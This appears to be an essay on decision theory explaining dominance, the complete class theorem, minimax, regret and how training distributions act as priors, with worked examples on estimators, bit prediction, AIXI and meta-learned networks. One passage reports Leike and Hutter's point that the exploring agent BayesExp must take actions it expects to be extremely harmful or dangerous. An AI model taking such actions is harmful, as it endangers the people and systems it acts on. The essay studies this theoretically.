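Now suppose the true means come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 9. Guessing zero has an average squared error of 9 for each mean, or 90 in total. Reporting the observations still has a total of 10. The Bayes-optimal rule multiplies each observation by 0.9, because the true means account for 90% of the observations' variance. Its error for each mean is 0.9(θᵢ + eᵢ) − θᵢ = 0.9eᵢ − 0.1θᵢ, which has an average square of 0.81 + 0.01 × 9 = 0.9, so the total is 9.

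For James–Stein we need the average of 1/S. Each observation now has variance 10, so S is 10T, where T is the sum of ten squared normal variables Zᵢ with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum Σ Zᵢ·Zᵢ/T is always 1, and by the same identity its average is 8 times the average of 1/T. So 1/T averages 1/8 and 1/S averages 1/80, which makes the average loss 10 − 64/80 = 9.2.

The same calculations work for any other variance. The table adds the results for true means that lie much closer to zero.

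| Rule | Dominated? | Average loss, variance 9 | Average loss, variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess zero | No | 90 | 1.0 |
| Report the observations | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| James–Stein | Yes | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| Bayes-optimal for that variance | No | 9.0 | 0.9 |

James–Stein is itself dominated. When S is below 8, its multiplier 1 − 8/S is negative, so it reverses the sign of every observation. Replacing the negative multiplier with zero lowers the risk in every state. Even so, when the variance is 9, the uncorrected rule's average loss is about a tenth of the loss from guessing zero. When the variance is 0.1, guessing zero is nearly optimal. The laboratory can't tell from the middle column which of these situations it is in.

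### Planting carrots to get apples

The examples so far have infinitely many states, and most of their bad rules have priors that put all the weight on one state, but neither feature is necessary for a bad rule to be undominated. Suppose a farmer wants apples and has no use for carrots. His field may be on a normal farm, where planting either crop yields ten of that crop, or on a strange farm, where planting either crop yields five of the other. The empty field looks the same either way.

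The farmer is 99 per cent sure that the farm is normal. By his own probabilities, planting apples yields 9.9 apples on average and planting carrots yields 0.05. Planting carrots is still undominated, because no other plan yields as many as five apples on the strange farm. Leaving the field empty yields no apples and is dominated. Dominance therefore rules out the empty field but not the carrots, although the two plans differ by only a twentieth of an apple on average and both fall almost ten apples short of planting apples.

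Planting carrots is optimal for any prior that gives the strange farm a probability of at least two thirds. A prior of 30 per cent normal and 70 per cent strange, for example, isn't extreme, but it isn't the farmer's. He can ignore his own probabilities completely and still follow an undominated plan, so a rule against dominated plans doesn't require him to maximise expected utility with the probabilities he has.

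### Are the undominated rules local optima?

Steinhardt (2014), in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, concludes that the complete class theorem identifies local optima but doesn't help anyone choose a good one. He would rather have a rule that is close to the best but isn't a local optimum than a local optimum that is far from the best. Yudkowsky replied that the theorem is still informative about non-Bayesian rules giving wrong answers. Steinhardt answered, "Many of those local optima will be horrible!" The example of the ten means supports his preference, since both dominated rules in the table are far better than guessing zero when the variance is 9.

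Yudkowsky said he could accept the criticism if the Bayesian rule's superiority were "unfair". His example was a plan to buy the winning lottery ticket, which makes more money than any sensible plan but which no realistic way of thinking would produce. He asked for a realistic frequentist algorithm and an explanation of why the Bayesian rule that beats it does so unfairly. James–Stein partly meets this request. The rule that scores 9.0 beats it by using the variance of the true means, which a laboratory often doesn't know. James–Stein instead estimates the multiplier from the data as 1 − 8/S, which averages exactly 0.9. But the 9.0 rule has this advantage under one prior, and dominance is a stricter comparison. The plan to buy a particular lottery ticket wins in one state and loses in the others, so it doesn't dominate a sensible plan. Replacing a negative multiplier with zero improves James–Stein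 in every state and needs no hidden knowledge.

Calling an undominated rule a "local optimum" is slightly misleading. The term normally means a point that no small change improves, but if we fix a prior, small changes do improve a bad undominated rule. If the farmer plants apples with probability 1 per cent and carrots otherwise, his expected harvest rises from 0.05 to about 0.15 apples. Mixing in a little of a better rule always helps, because the average loss of a lottery between two rules lies between their average losses. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that training would stop at a bad undominated policy, though a network's architecture might prevent a particular improvement. A commenter suggested a more accurate description, the "risk-Pareto frontier" of all estimators. The commenter also persuaded Steinhardt, who had claimed that every non-Bayesian method is strictly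 worse than some Bayesian one, to say "at least as bad" instead.

Steinhardt also argues that frequentists do have ways to choose a rule, such as minimax. For a single coin forecast under squared error, minimax chooses a forecast of one half. In the problem of the ten means, it rules out guessing zero, whose risk has no upper limit. But he overstates the case when he says that minimax methods also provide local optima. As the variance of the true means grows, the Bayes-optimal average loss approaches 10, so no rule can have a worst-case risk below 10. Reporting the observations has a worst-case risk of 10 and is therefore minimax, although James–Stein dominates it. Minimax can also be a poor choice for someone who has good information. In the farm example, it plants apples with probability one third, which guarantees an average of 3.3 apples on either farm. The farmer who is 99 per cent sure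 gives up two thirds of his expected harvest for this guarantee.

### Four standards for a forecasting system

Statisticians use "admissible" for more than one standard. Polson and Zantedeschi consider a system with four parts, each with its own standard:

- A *predictor* is admissible if no other predictor dominates it, in the sense used so far.
- A *running test* keeps a score of the evidence against a hypothesis. The score starts at 1 and, if the hypothesis is true, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the tester decides to stop. The test is admissible if no other such test always has at least as high a score and sometimes a higher one.
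- A *prediction set* has to contain the next outcome with at least some stated probability, such as 90 per cent. It is admissible if no other set in an agreed family meets that target, is never larger on average and is sometimes smaller.
- A *strategy* for repeated forecasts meets the last standard if its average loss per round approaches that of someone who knows the state. A strategy either reaches this target or doesn't, without any comparison with rivals, so the paper calls the standard "boundary-feasibility".

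The main theorem is that none of the four classes contains another, so for every ordered pair of standards, some system meets the first and fails the second. Most such systems are easy to construct, because one part can be good while another is bad. For example, a system can combine a Bayesian predictor with a test that throws away a fixed fraction of its score at every step. Polson and Zantedeschi acknowledge that the result may look true by definition, since the parts are different kinds of thing.

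The forecaster who always announces 0.3 is more informative, because he serves as both predictor and strategy under the same loss. He is undominated, yet his average loss on a coin of bias 0.7 never approaches the minimum. For the reverse case, in which a dominated rule performs well, the proof pairs a good strategy with a different, dominated predictor, but a single rule can also serve as the example. Suppose a forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between announcing 0.2 and 0.8 in the first round, then uses the formula with the added half. Her expected loss in the first round is 0.916, whatever the bias of the coin she is predicting. Announcing one half would have given a loss of 0.693, so her rule is dominated. Averaged over a thousand rounds, the extra loss is about 0.0002 a round.

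A prior with full support helps much more when data keep arriving. A forecaster who always announces 0.3 has a prior that no evidence can change. If the possible biases form a closed interval strictly between 0 and 1, a forecaster with a smooth full-support prior is undominated, and his average loss also approaches the minimum. Full support doesn't help the farmer in this way, because his field looks the same on both farms and he plants only once.

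### What dominance does exclude

In a small problem, dominance can still eliminate most of the available policies. The engineer with the warning panel has nine rules without randomisation. Once lotteries are allowed, dominance eliminates six of them, including every rule that ever has him wait, and leaves only following the panel, always driving north and always driving south. For example, driving north if the panel points north and otherwise waiting has risk vector (1.6, 8.2), and it is dominated by tossing a coin between always driving north and following the panel, which gives (0.9, 5.4). If faults are equally likely at the two plants, the six eliminated rules also have the highest average losses, from 4.9 to 8, compared with 1.8 for following the panel and 4.5 for always driving north or always driving south.

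Looking for dominated rules has also led to better estimates in practice. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) applied James–Stein and related rules to baseball averages, rates of toxoplasmosis infection and a computer simulation of a standard statistical test. In all three cases, the mean squared error was less than half that of the sample means.

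However, how well dominance separates the engineer's good rules from the bad ones depends on the odds. If 99 per cent of faults are in the north, always driving south has an average loss of 8.91, the worst of the nine rules, but is still undominated. Driving north if the panel points north and otherwise waiting is dominated, but its average loss of 1.67 is lower than the 1.8 from following the panel. This problem has only two states, and each state added to a problem is another in which a bad rule might do better than all its rivals, which would leave it undominated.

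## Why a large enough set of states leaves every policy undominated

If a problem has enough states, none of its policies is dominated, so a rule against dominated policies excludes nothing. Eight states are enough for a simple prediction problem.

### Predicting three bits

A predictor guesses three bits in order and sees each bit after guessing it. The loss is the number of wrong guesses, and the states are the eight possible sequences. A predictor without randomisation consists of seven guesses: one for the first bit, one for the second bit after each possible first bit, and one for the third bit after each possible pair. Each guess can be 0 or 1, so there are 2⁷ = 128 such predictors. The table gives the errors of three of them and the expected errors of a predictor that tosses a fair coin for every guess.

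| Sequence | Always guess 0 | Guess 0, then copy the last bit | Guess 1, then guess the opposite of the last bit | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 010 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 101 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 110 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 111 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Each of the 128 predictors makes 12 errors in total across the eight sequences. Four sequences start with 0 and four with 1, so either first guess is wrong for four of them. Of the four that start with 0, two continue with 0 and two with 1, so the second guess is wrong for two. It is also wrong for two of the four that start with 1, which makes four more errors. Each of the four possible pairs of opening bits belongs to two sequences that differ only in the third bit, so the third guess is wrong for one of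 the two, which makes the last four errors.

A predictor that dominated another would make no more errors on any sequence and fewer on at least one, so its total would be lower. Since all the totals are equal, no predictor dominates another. A lottery over predictors also has an expected total of 12, so randomising can't produce a dominating policy either. Every policy for this problem is therefore undominated, including the two in the table that always make opposite guesses.

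The proof works for sequences of any length. With n bits, the predictor is wrong on half the continuations at every step, so its errors over all sequences always total n·2ⁿ⁻¹. For ten bits there are 2¹⁰²³ deterministic predictors, a number with 308 digits, and none is dominated.

### No free lunch

The three-bit predictors all have the same distribution of errors, as well as the same total. Each one gets one sequence completely right, makes one error on three sequences, makes two errors on three others, and gets the remaining sequence completely wrong. This is because anyone who knows a predictor's seven guesses and which of its guesses were right can work out the sequence, so each of the eight possible records of hits and misses belongs to exactly one sequence.

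David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s extend this kind of result to machine learning. Suppose a learning algorithm is given the correct answers for some inputs and has to guess the rest. Averaged with equal weight over every possible assignment of answers to inputs, all algorithms have the same error rate on the unseen inputs. The bit predictors are a special case. After 99 ones in a row, the next bit can be 1 or 0, and either guess is right in one of those two cases.

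The theorems concern averages under a prior that gives all sequences equal weight. Under this prior, each bit is a fair coin toss, so past bits carry no information about the next one. Under other weights, predictors can differ in their average number of errors. Suppose the first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and each later bit repeats the one before it with probability 0.9. The predictor that copies the last bit then makes 0.7 errors on average, and the one that guesses the opposite bit makes 2.3. Both are still undominated, because dominance doesn't depend on the weights.

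Policies can also be undominated when their totals differ. Suppose the predictor announces a probability that the next bit is a 1, and the loss is the squared error. Always announcing one half gives a loss of 0.75 on every sequence, or 6 in total, while always announcing zero gives 12 in total. Yet no rival dominates any predictor that doesn't randomise its announcements. For any rival that differs from the predictor, there is a sequence in which the next bit is 0 whenever the rival announces the higher probability and 1 whenever it announces the lower one. The rival has the higher loss on that sequence. Dominance still excludes predictors that draw their announcements at random, because announcing the mean of the distribution they draw from gives a lower expected loss on every sequence.

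### Adding states to the engineer's problem

The number of the engineer's nine rules that dominance eliminates depends on how finely we divide the states. If the panel's reading is part of the state, as in Demski's repair, there are four states, one for each combination of the fault's location and the reading.

With two states, following the panel dominated the rule of driving to the plant that the panel does not point at. With four states, neither rule dominates the other, because following the panel has a loss of 0 when the panel is right and 9 when it is wrong, and the opposite rule has these losses reversed. The panel's reliability, which was part of each state's description, now depends on how the prior weights the four states. If the panel is usually wrong under the prior, the optimal rule is to drive to the other plant.

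A coin toss between the two trips still dominates waiting, so we need states in which waiting does better than the coin toss. We add six states, one for each pair of a panel reading x and an action a. In the state for x and a, the panel always shows x, action a has a loss of 0, and the other two actions have a loss of 9. For example, in the state for "north" and "wait", the panel points north, but somebody is already bringing the broken machine to the depot.

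Any rule d, randomised or not, has risk 9(1 − d(a | x)) in the state for x and a. A rule that dominated d could not have a higher risk than d in any of these states, so after each reading it would have to take every action at least as often as d does. The probabilities of the three actions add up to one, so it would have to take each action exactly as often as d does, which would make it the same rule. So no rule dominates d.

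The same construction works for any problem with finitely many observations and actions. If there are also finitely many states, the complete class theorem implies that every policy is Bayes-optimal for some full-support prior. Similarly, a biologist can call a strain of bacteria dominated only if her list of ponds leaves out those that favour the strain. Adding states does not change how much the engineer loses by waiting when a machine at one of the plants has broken down.

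The construction needs states in which the action is the better choice. If the three-bit predictor could decline to guess, but each refusal counted as two errors, declining would do worse than guessing on every sequence, and dominance would exclude it.

### The pencil on the desk

Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility, part 4*, describes someone at his desk at home who considers stabbing the nearest pencil into his eye. In one possible world, gods will give him the greatest possible reward for doing so. Any policy that stabs with a probability below 1 on seeing the desk does worse in that world than one that always stabs, so it can't dominate that policy. Carlsmith concludes that stabbing is Pareto optimal. However, this world only rules out dominance by policies that respond differently to the desk. Another policy could respond the same way to the desk and do better after other observations,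 so ruling out dominance entirely takes a similar world for each thing the person might see.

Carlsmith thinks one could do the same for any action in response to any observation. With enough strange worlds, he writes, Pareto optimality might come "basically (or entirely), for free". He still counts the complete class theorem as a point in favour of maximising expected utility, partly because it excludes a large share of possible policies in small examples. But his own example makes this a weak reason to expect the theorem to exclude many policies when someone faces the real world and can rule out few of the ways it might be.

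A commenter made a similar objection in *Stupid Questions Open Thread Round 4*, a LessWrong forum discussion that began in 2012. Another participant had asked how the theorem supports expected utility maximisation. The commenter explained the theorem, then warned that if each pair of a world and an observation counts as a separate world, every decision will have some prior that justifies it.

The commenter's example is a prior on which the universe ends after N steps with probability 2⁻ᴺ, so an agent at any step thinks there is an even chance that this step is the last. Let f be any procedure that gives an output f(X) for every possible input X. The agent gets an extra reward if the universe ends just after it has seen X and its last output was f(X). Each output might be the last, so following f is optimal, however foolish f is. The commenter concluded that the theorem isn't very interesting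 unless there are few possible worlds.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a general result of this kind for agents that act over time. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It aims for a high total reward, with later rewards possibly discounted. An environment fixes the probabilities of observations and rewards given everything the agent has done, so it corresponds to a state. A policy chooses an action for every possible history. If the states include every computable environment, meaning roughly every one that a computer program could simulate, then every policy is Pareto optimal.

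The proof uses what Leike and Hutter call "buddy environments" to show that no policy is dominated. Take any policy and suppose a second policy dominates it. The two must act differently somewhere, so consider an earliest history after which they act differently and the second does better. The buddy environment produces the observations and rewards of that history, then gives a reward of 1 at every later step if the agent takes the first policy's action, and 0 at every later step otherwise. Both policies receive the same rewards until they disagree, so the second does worse in this environment and cannot dominate the first.

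If each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before and the policies first disagree at the third step, the gap is 81 per cent of the highest possible total. The environment is very simple, because a program for it has to store only one finite history and one action, even if no program could compute the whole policy. Leike and Hutter note that the environment has finitely many internal states, so the result also holds for classes much smaller than the class of all computable environments.

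Their main target was AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent. AIXI gives every computable environment some positive weight, updates on what it sees, and maximises expected discounted reward. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but so is an agent that always does nothing.

### An agent that never explores

A full-support prior doesn't protect AIXI from behaving badly either. For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter construct a prior that makes AIXI stick to it. They add a hypothesis with a very large weight to an ordinary full-support prior. This hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary prior as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but predicts a reward of 0 forever once the agent takes any other action, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. They call the combined prior *dogmatic*.

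To construct it, we pick a small number ε and give the second hypothesis and the ordinary prior weights in the ratio 1 to ε. With ε = 0.01, the threat of hell has about 99 per cent of the weight. Rewards are at most 1, so deviating from the policy has an expected value of at most ε/(1 + ε) of the highest possible total, or about 0.0099. If the agent expects more than 0.01 of that total from continuing, it continues. Nothing it observes while obeying can weaken its belief in the threat, because both hypotheses predict the same observations until it deviates.

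Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each error, and the policy predicts every third bit correctly. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for this policy keeps getting a third of the bits right, although random guessing would get half. It even learns to predict its poor rewards correctly.

A smooth full-support prior leads a forecaster to good predictions of coin flips because his forecasts don't affect the flips, but AIXI's data depend on its actions. The threat of later punishment also deters only an agent that cares about future rewards, so AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences if it considers only the next reward.

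### Fewer states

One could reply that gods who reward eye-stabbing are absurd and that we should list only plausible states. Dominance could then exclude policies again. For example, if we remove the six added states from the engineer's problem, waiting is dominated again.

In the three-bit problem, suppose we know that the sequence changes at most once, which excludes 010 and 101. After 01 the next bit must be 1, and after 10 it must be 0. Any predictor that guesses otherwise in either case is dominated by one that corrects the mistake. That eliminates 96 of the 128 predictors. The other 32 are all undominated, including one that guesses a change whenever one is possible. It makes a total of nine errors over the six remaining sequences, while a predictor that first guesses 0 and then copies the last bit makes seven.

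Restricting the set of environments can help AIXI too. Leike and Hutter mention a class of environments in which the agent can always return to any situation, so no mistake is permanent. If the agent also weighs rewards over an ever longer stretch of the future as time passes, the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the best possible performance in this class, even with the dogmatic prior.

But someone has to know that the sequence changes at most once, or that no mistake is permanent. Dominance is defined for a given list of states, so it can't justify leaving any out. Leaving out a state is also riskier than giving it a small weight, because a policy chosen using the shorter list may do arbitrarily badly if the missing state is the true one.

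### Simpler states count for more

Another reply is to keep every state but give the strange ones little weight. This changes which policies do well on average, as training does when it presents some sequences more often than others. But dominance doesn't depend on the weights, so every policy remains undominated, and the selection among them comes entirely from the weights.

One natural choice is to give more weight to simpler environments. AIXI does this by counting an environment as simple if a short program can produce it. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight. The length depends on the choice of *universal Turing machine*, an idealised general-purpose computer that acts here much like a programming language. An environment that takes a thousand bits to describe in one language might take ten in another.

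The choice of universal machine matters little for pure prediction in the long run. Changing the machine changes the number of errors on a computable sequence by at most a constant, since a program for one machine can run on the other with a fixed translator in front. That constant can exceed the length of a short sequence, so the bound guarantees nothing for three bits. Leike and Hutter show that an agent whose actions affect its data has no such protection, because some universal machine yields the dogmatic prior. They also construct a machine on which all actions look equally good to an agent with a fixed lifespan. It scrambles the agent's actions at random before passing them to the environment, so what the agent sees doesn't depend on what it does. Every policy is then optimal under the same full-support prior, as every bit predictor is under equal weights.

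To exclude such machines as unnatural, Hutter had suggested accepting a machine only if a short program lets a chosen reference machine imitate it. One could also require a short program in the other direction. But with ε = 0.01, the machine behind the dogmatic prior can imitate the reference machine with at most 7 extra bits. The program that lets the reference machine imitate it has to contain the protected policy, so that program is short if the policy is simple. Doing nothing is a very simple policy, so a limit on program length would exclude priors that protect elaborate policies more easily than one that protects doing nothing. Leike and Hutter also point out that someone must still choose the reference machine. They report that Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but the weights he sought do not exist.

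The choice of universal machine also affects how intelligent AIXI appears. The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence is a policy's average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a simplicity prior that depends on the machine. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some universal machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses a different machine. Simplicity may still be a good guide to which environments are likely, but the theorem doesn't justify preferring simplicity or any particular way of measuring it.

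### Guarding against the worst sequence

A third reply is to replace dominance with a more demanding standard. Minimax, the rule Wald suggested for cases without a prior, does distinguish between the bit predictors. Any predictor that doesn't randomise gets all three bits wrong on some sequence, so its worst case is three errors. Tossing a fair coin for each bit gives 1.5 expected errors on every sequence. No predictor can guarantee fewer, because each averages 1.5 over the eight sequences, and only tossing a fair coin every time keeps the worst case at 1.5.

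Minimax therefore selects a single policy where dominance excluded none, but that policy never learns. It still guesses 1 half the time after a million zeros. This is unavoidable when every sequence is allowed, because any policy that then guesses 0 more often than 1 does worse than 1.5 on some sequence.

If the states are all computable environments, minimax doesn't rule out any policy. One of those environments gives a reward of 0 at every step whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same worst case. How useful minimax is depends on which states are listed, as with dominance. Using it also requires a reason to consider only the worst state.

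### Doing nearly as well as an expert

A predictor can learn without a prior over sequences if we judge it against a set of other predictors, called *experts*. Its *regret* on a sequence is the number of errors it makes minus the number the best expert makes on that sequence. The goal is to keep regret low on every sequence, including those on which all the experts do badly.

Suppose the three-bit problem has two experts, one that always guesses 0 and one that always guesses 1. The better expert makes no errors on 000 and 111 and one error on each of the other six sequences, so it averages 0.75 errors over all eight. Every predictor averages 1.5 errors, so its regret averages 0.75, and no predictor can guarantee regret below 0.75.

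A predictor that follows this rule achieves exactly 0.75 on every sequence. It tosses a coin for the first guess. With probability 3/4 it guesses that the second bit will repeat the first, and otherwise that it will differ. If the first two bits agree, it guesses that the third will match them, and if they differ, it tosses a coin again.

| Sequence | Errors of the better expert | Expected errors, coin tossing | Expected errors, rule above |
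|---|---|---|---|
| 000 or 111 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Any other | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

This rule does learn. It makes 0.75 fewer errors on the two constant sequences, but 0.25 more on the six mixed ones.

For longer sequences, a common method starts every expert with the same weight and reduces an expert's weight by a fixed factor after each error. For each guess, the predictor picks an expert with probability proportional to its weight and copies that expert's guess. With N experts and T guesses, a suitable factor keeps the expected regret below √(½ T ln N) on every sequence. For 10,000 guesses, this bound is about 59 errors with two experts, or 0.6 per cent of the guesses, and about 186 with a thousand experts.

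The best rule now depends on the choice of experts, as it would otherwise depend on a prior. Suppose we replace the two constant experts with one that always guesses 010 and one that always guesses 101. The best rule then guesses, with probability 3/4, that the second bit will differ from the first, so the same first bit now shifts the guess in the opposite direction. If all eight fixed sequences serve as experts, then whatever the bits are, one expert guesses every bit correctly. The regret therefore equals the number of errors, and the best rule is once again to toss a coin. A rule can also have low regret and still make many errors if all the experts make many errors.

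Comparing an agent with the best policy is harder when the agent's actions can have permanent effects. A single wrong action may already have lost it all future reward, while a policy that acted differently keeps collecting rewards. Leike and Hutter therefore consider standards that compare the agent's prospects with the best still achievable from its current position. No policy can meet the strong version, which requires the gap to shrink to zero in every computable environment. The weak version requires only that the gap, averaged over time, shrinks to zero. AIXI does not meet the weak version, but BayesExp, a policy that adds bouts of exploration to a Bayesian agent, does.

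Leike and Hutter doubt that the weak version is a good standard either. An agent can meet it by walking into a trap, because the best reward achievable there may be very low and easy to obtain. BayesExp must also take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, because some computable environment rewards them.

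## The argument that average performance selects one prior, that of the training distribution

Dominance, minimax and regret bounds all compare policies without weighting the states. Training lowers an average loss, which weights each state by how often it comes up in training. The argument is that a well-trained system should therefore behave as if its prior were the training distribution. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) develops this argument for networks that adapt to new tasks from experience. If the argument is right, it explains where a trained system's prior comes from, which the complete class theorem does not.

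### From an average to a prior

Training tends to lower Σₛ D(s) · R(s, d), the prior-weighted sum of risks with the training distribution D as the prior. A policy with the lowest achievable average training loss is therefore Bayes-optimal for D.

In this argument, we know the prior before training starts and can use it to predict the policy, whereas the complete class theorem starts with an undominated rule and finds a prior that fits it afterwards. The argument also needs no hyperplane or lotteries. The prediction depends on the assumption that training reaches the minimum, and the rest follows from the definition of Bayes-optimality.

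Suppose a training program simulates the farmer's field and makes 99 per cent of the farms normal. Training then strongly favours planting apples over planting carrots, although neither plan dominates the other. The gods who reward eye-stabbing affect average performance only if somebody includes them in the simulation.

All 128 three-bit predictors are undominated, but if each bit in the training sequences matches the previous one nine times in ten, as in the earlier example, only two have the lowest average loss. Both predict that the previous bit will repeat, and they differ only in their first guess.

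### Excess log loss is a divergence

With log loss, we can also calculate exactly how much a system loses by departing from the ideal. Let x be a whole sequence of data, such as a record of coin flips, and let Q(x) be the probability that the system gives it. The *mixture* of the training tasks is the overall probability of x when the training program first draws a state and then draws data from that state:

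M(x) = Σₛ D(s) · P(x | s)

The system's average loss depends on the tasks only through this mixture:

−Σₛ D(s) · Σₓ P(x | s) · ln Q(x) = −Σₓ M(x) · ln Q(x)

A system whose predictions match the mixture has an average loss of −Σₓ M(x) · ln M(x). Subtracting this from the loss above gives

Σₓ M(x) · ln(M(x)/Q(x))

This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the mixture to the system's predictions. It is the average of ln(p/q) over data drawn from the mixture, where p is the probability that the mixture gives the data and q is the probability that the system gives them. Because ln t is never above t − 1 and equals it only at t = 1, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the system gives every sequence the same probability as the mixture. So the mixture has the lowest achievable average loss, and the divergence is the amount by which the system's average loss exceeds it.

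The mixture's probability for the next symbol is a weighted average of the symbol's probabilities in the different states. The weight on each state is proportional to D(s) times the probability of the data so far in that state. Bayes's theorem gives the same weights to someone who starts with D as a prior and updates on the data. Statisticians call the resulting forecast the *posterior predictive distribution*.

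### Three heads in three tosses

A network receives the results of three coin tosses and outputs the probability that the fourth will land heads. The coin's bias, q, changes from one training sequence to the next. In one version of the training, all biases from 0 to 1 are equally likely, while in the other they follow the distribution Beta(10, 10), whose density is proportional to q⁹(1 − q)⁹. This density peaks at one half, and about 95 per cent of the coins drawn from it have a bias between 0.29 and 0.71.

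If all three tosses land heads, the ideal forecast is 0.8 after training on uniform biases and 13/23, or about 0.57, after training on Beta(10, 10). The second forecast is lower because someone who has mostly seen nearly fair coins should treat three heads in a row largely as luck. In general, after n tosses with h heads, the ideal forecasts are (h + 1)/(n + 2) for uniform biases and (h + 10)/(n + 20) for Beta(10, 10).

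A network can learn these numbers from frequencies in its training data, without doing anything that looks like updating. With uniform biases, the chance of three heads in a row is the average of q³, which is 1/4, and the chance of four is the average of q⁴, which is 1/5. So out of 1,000 training sequences, about 250 start with three heads, and about 200 of those continue with a fourth. With Beta(10, 10), about 143 start with three heads and about 81 of those continue with a fourth. In each case, the network minimises log loss on the sequences that start with three heads by giving a fourth head a probability equal to the share that continue.

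Both rules are undominated. A rule that dominated the uniform rule would have an average loss at least as low for uniform biases, and under log loss only the uniform rule itself achieves that. The same reasoning protects the other rule. The average losses on the fourth toss are nevertheless different:

| Rule | Training on uniform biases | Training on Beta(10, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2) | 0.587 | 0.739 |
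| (heads + 10)/(tosses + 20) | 0.654 | 0.690 |
| Always announce 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Always announce 0.3 | 0.780 | 0.780 |

Each of the first two rules has the lowest average loss on its own training distribution. On nearly fair coins, the uniform rule does worse than ignoring the tosses, because it adjusts its forecast too much after only three of them. The excess average loss is 0.067 for the Beta rule on uniform biases and 0.049 for the uniform rule on nearly fair coins. Each figure is the divergence between the two rules' forecasts, averaged over the possible results of the first three tosses.

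The difference shrinks with more tosses. After 80 heads in 100 tosses, the forecasts are 0.79 and 0.75, and after 800 in 1,000 they are 0.80 and 0.79. The training distribution therefore matters most when a system has little data about its current task.

### Learning inside an episode

Ortega and colleagues wrote about *memory-based meta-learning*, in which a network with a memory trains on many short episodes, each with its own task. In the coin example, an episode is one coin. The parameters stay fixed during an episode, so the network can store what it learns about the current coin only in its memory. Training adjusts the parameters that determine how the memory changes with each toss. The training program draws a bias, which it never gives the network, then draws some tosses and scores the network's forecasts. The average score over many episodes estimates the sum weighted by D. Nobody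 has to write down the mixture or calculate an update, which is useful when the tasks are too complicated for that.

The theory also covers rewards. Suppose a network has two pulls on a machine with two levers, and each success pays 1. One lever pays out with a known probability of 0.55. The other's probability varies between episodes and averages 0.5. Pulling the known lever twice pays 1.10 on average. If the unknown probabilities are uniformly distributed, the network does better by trying the unknown lever first, then pulling it again if it pays and switching to the known lever if it doesn't. One success raises the unknown lever's expected payout to 2/3, so this policy averages 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.55, or about 1.108. If the probabilities instead follow a Beta(10, 10) distribution, one success raises the expected payout only to 11/21, or about 0.52, which is still below 0.55. Trying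 the unknown lever then averages at most 1.05, so the best policy never tries it.

Neither policy dominates the other, and the training distribution determines whether exploring is worthwhile. Under Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, AIXI doesn't explore because it expects exploration to lead to a hell that may not exist. An ideally trained agent would avoid exploring for this reason only if enough of its training tasks really punished exploration.

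Ortega and colleagues also make a claim about the network's memory. As Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, the claim is that the memory keeps track of *sufficient statistics*, the summary of past data that an optimal policy needs. For a coin, the numbers of heads and tails are enough, whatever the order of the tosses. This claim goes beyond the derivation, which concerns only forecasts and actions. A network that stored every toss in order could have the same average loss, so the claim needs evidence from inside trained networks.

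### Tables of data and examples in a prompt

The designers of *prior-data fitted networks* put this argument into practice. They write a program that generates artificial datasets, train a network to predict held-out entries of each dataset from the rest, and then apply the network to real datasets without further training. *Position: The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) describes this training as fitting a prior once, when the method is developed, and writes the training loss as a constant plus a divergence between the network's predictions and the posterior predictive distribution. The designers don't need a formula for the prior, because the program draws datasets from it.

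Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) state in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* that, for any distribution of tasks, a predictor's excess log loss equals its expected divergence from the posterior predictive distribution for those tasks. The optimal predictor is unique except on data with probability zero, and a different distribution of tasks has a different optimum. Training a network on invented tables therefore pushes it toward the best predictions for those tables, which may not be the best for a hospital's records.

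The same reasoning applies to *in-context learning*, in which a language model works out a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, analyse prompts that come from a mixture of task types. Each prompt has its own function, and the model sees noisy examples of that function before predicting its value at a new input. They split the average squared-error loss into two terms. The *posterior variance* is the loss of the Bayes-optimal predictor, which comes from not knowing the function. The *Bayes gap* is the average squared difference between the model's predictions and the Bayes-optimal predictor's.

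Suppose we score forecasts for the coin with uniform biases after three tosses by their squared distance from the true bias. The posterior variance averages 0.033, which is the lowest average error any predictor can achieve. The Beta rule has a Bayes gap of 0.031, so its average error is the sum of the two, 0.064. Wakayama and Suzuki call this kind of identity classical, and it holds for every architecture. They add a bound on the Bayes gap for a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

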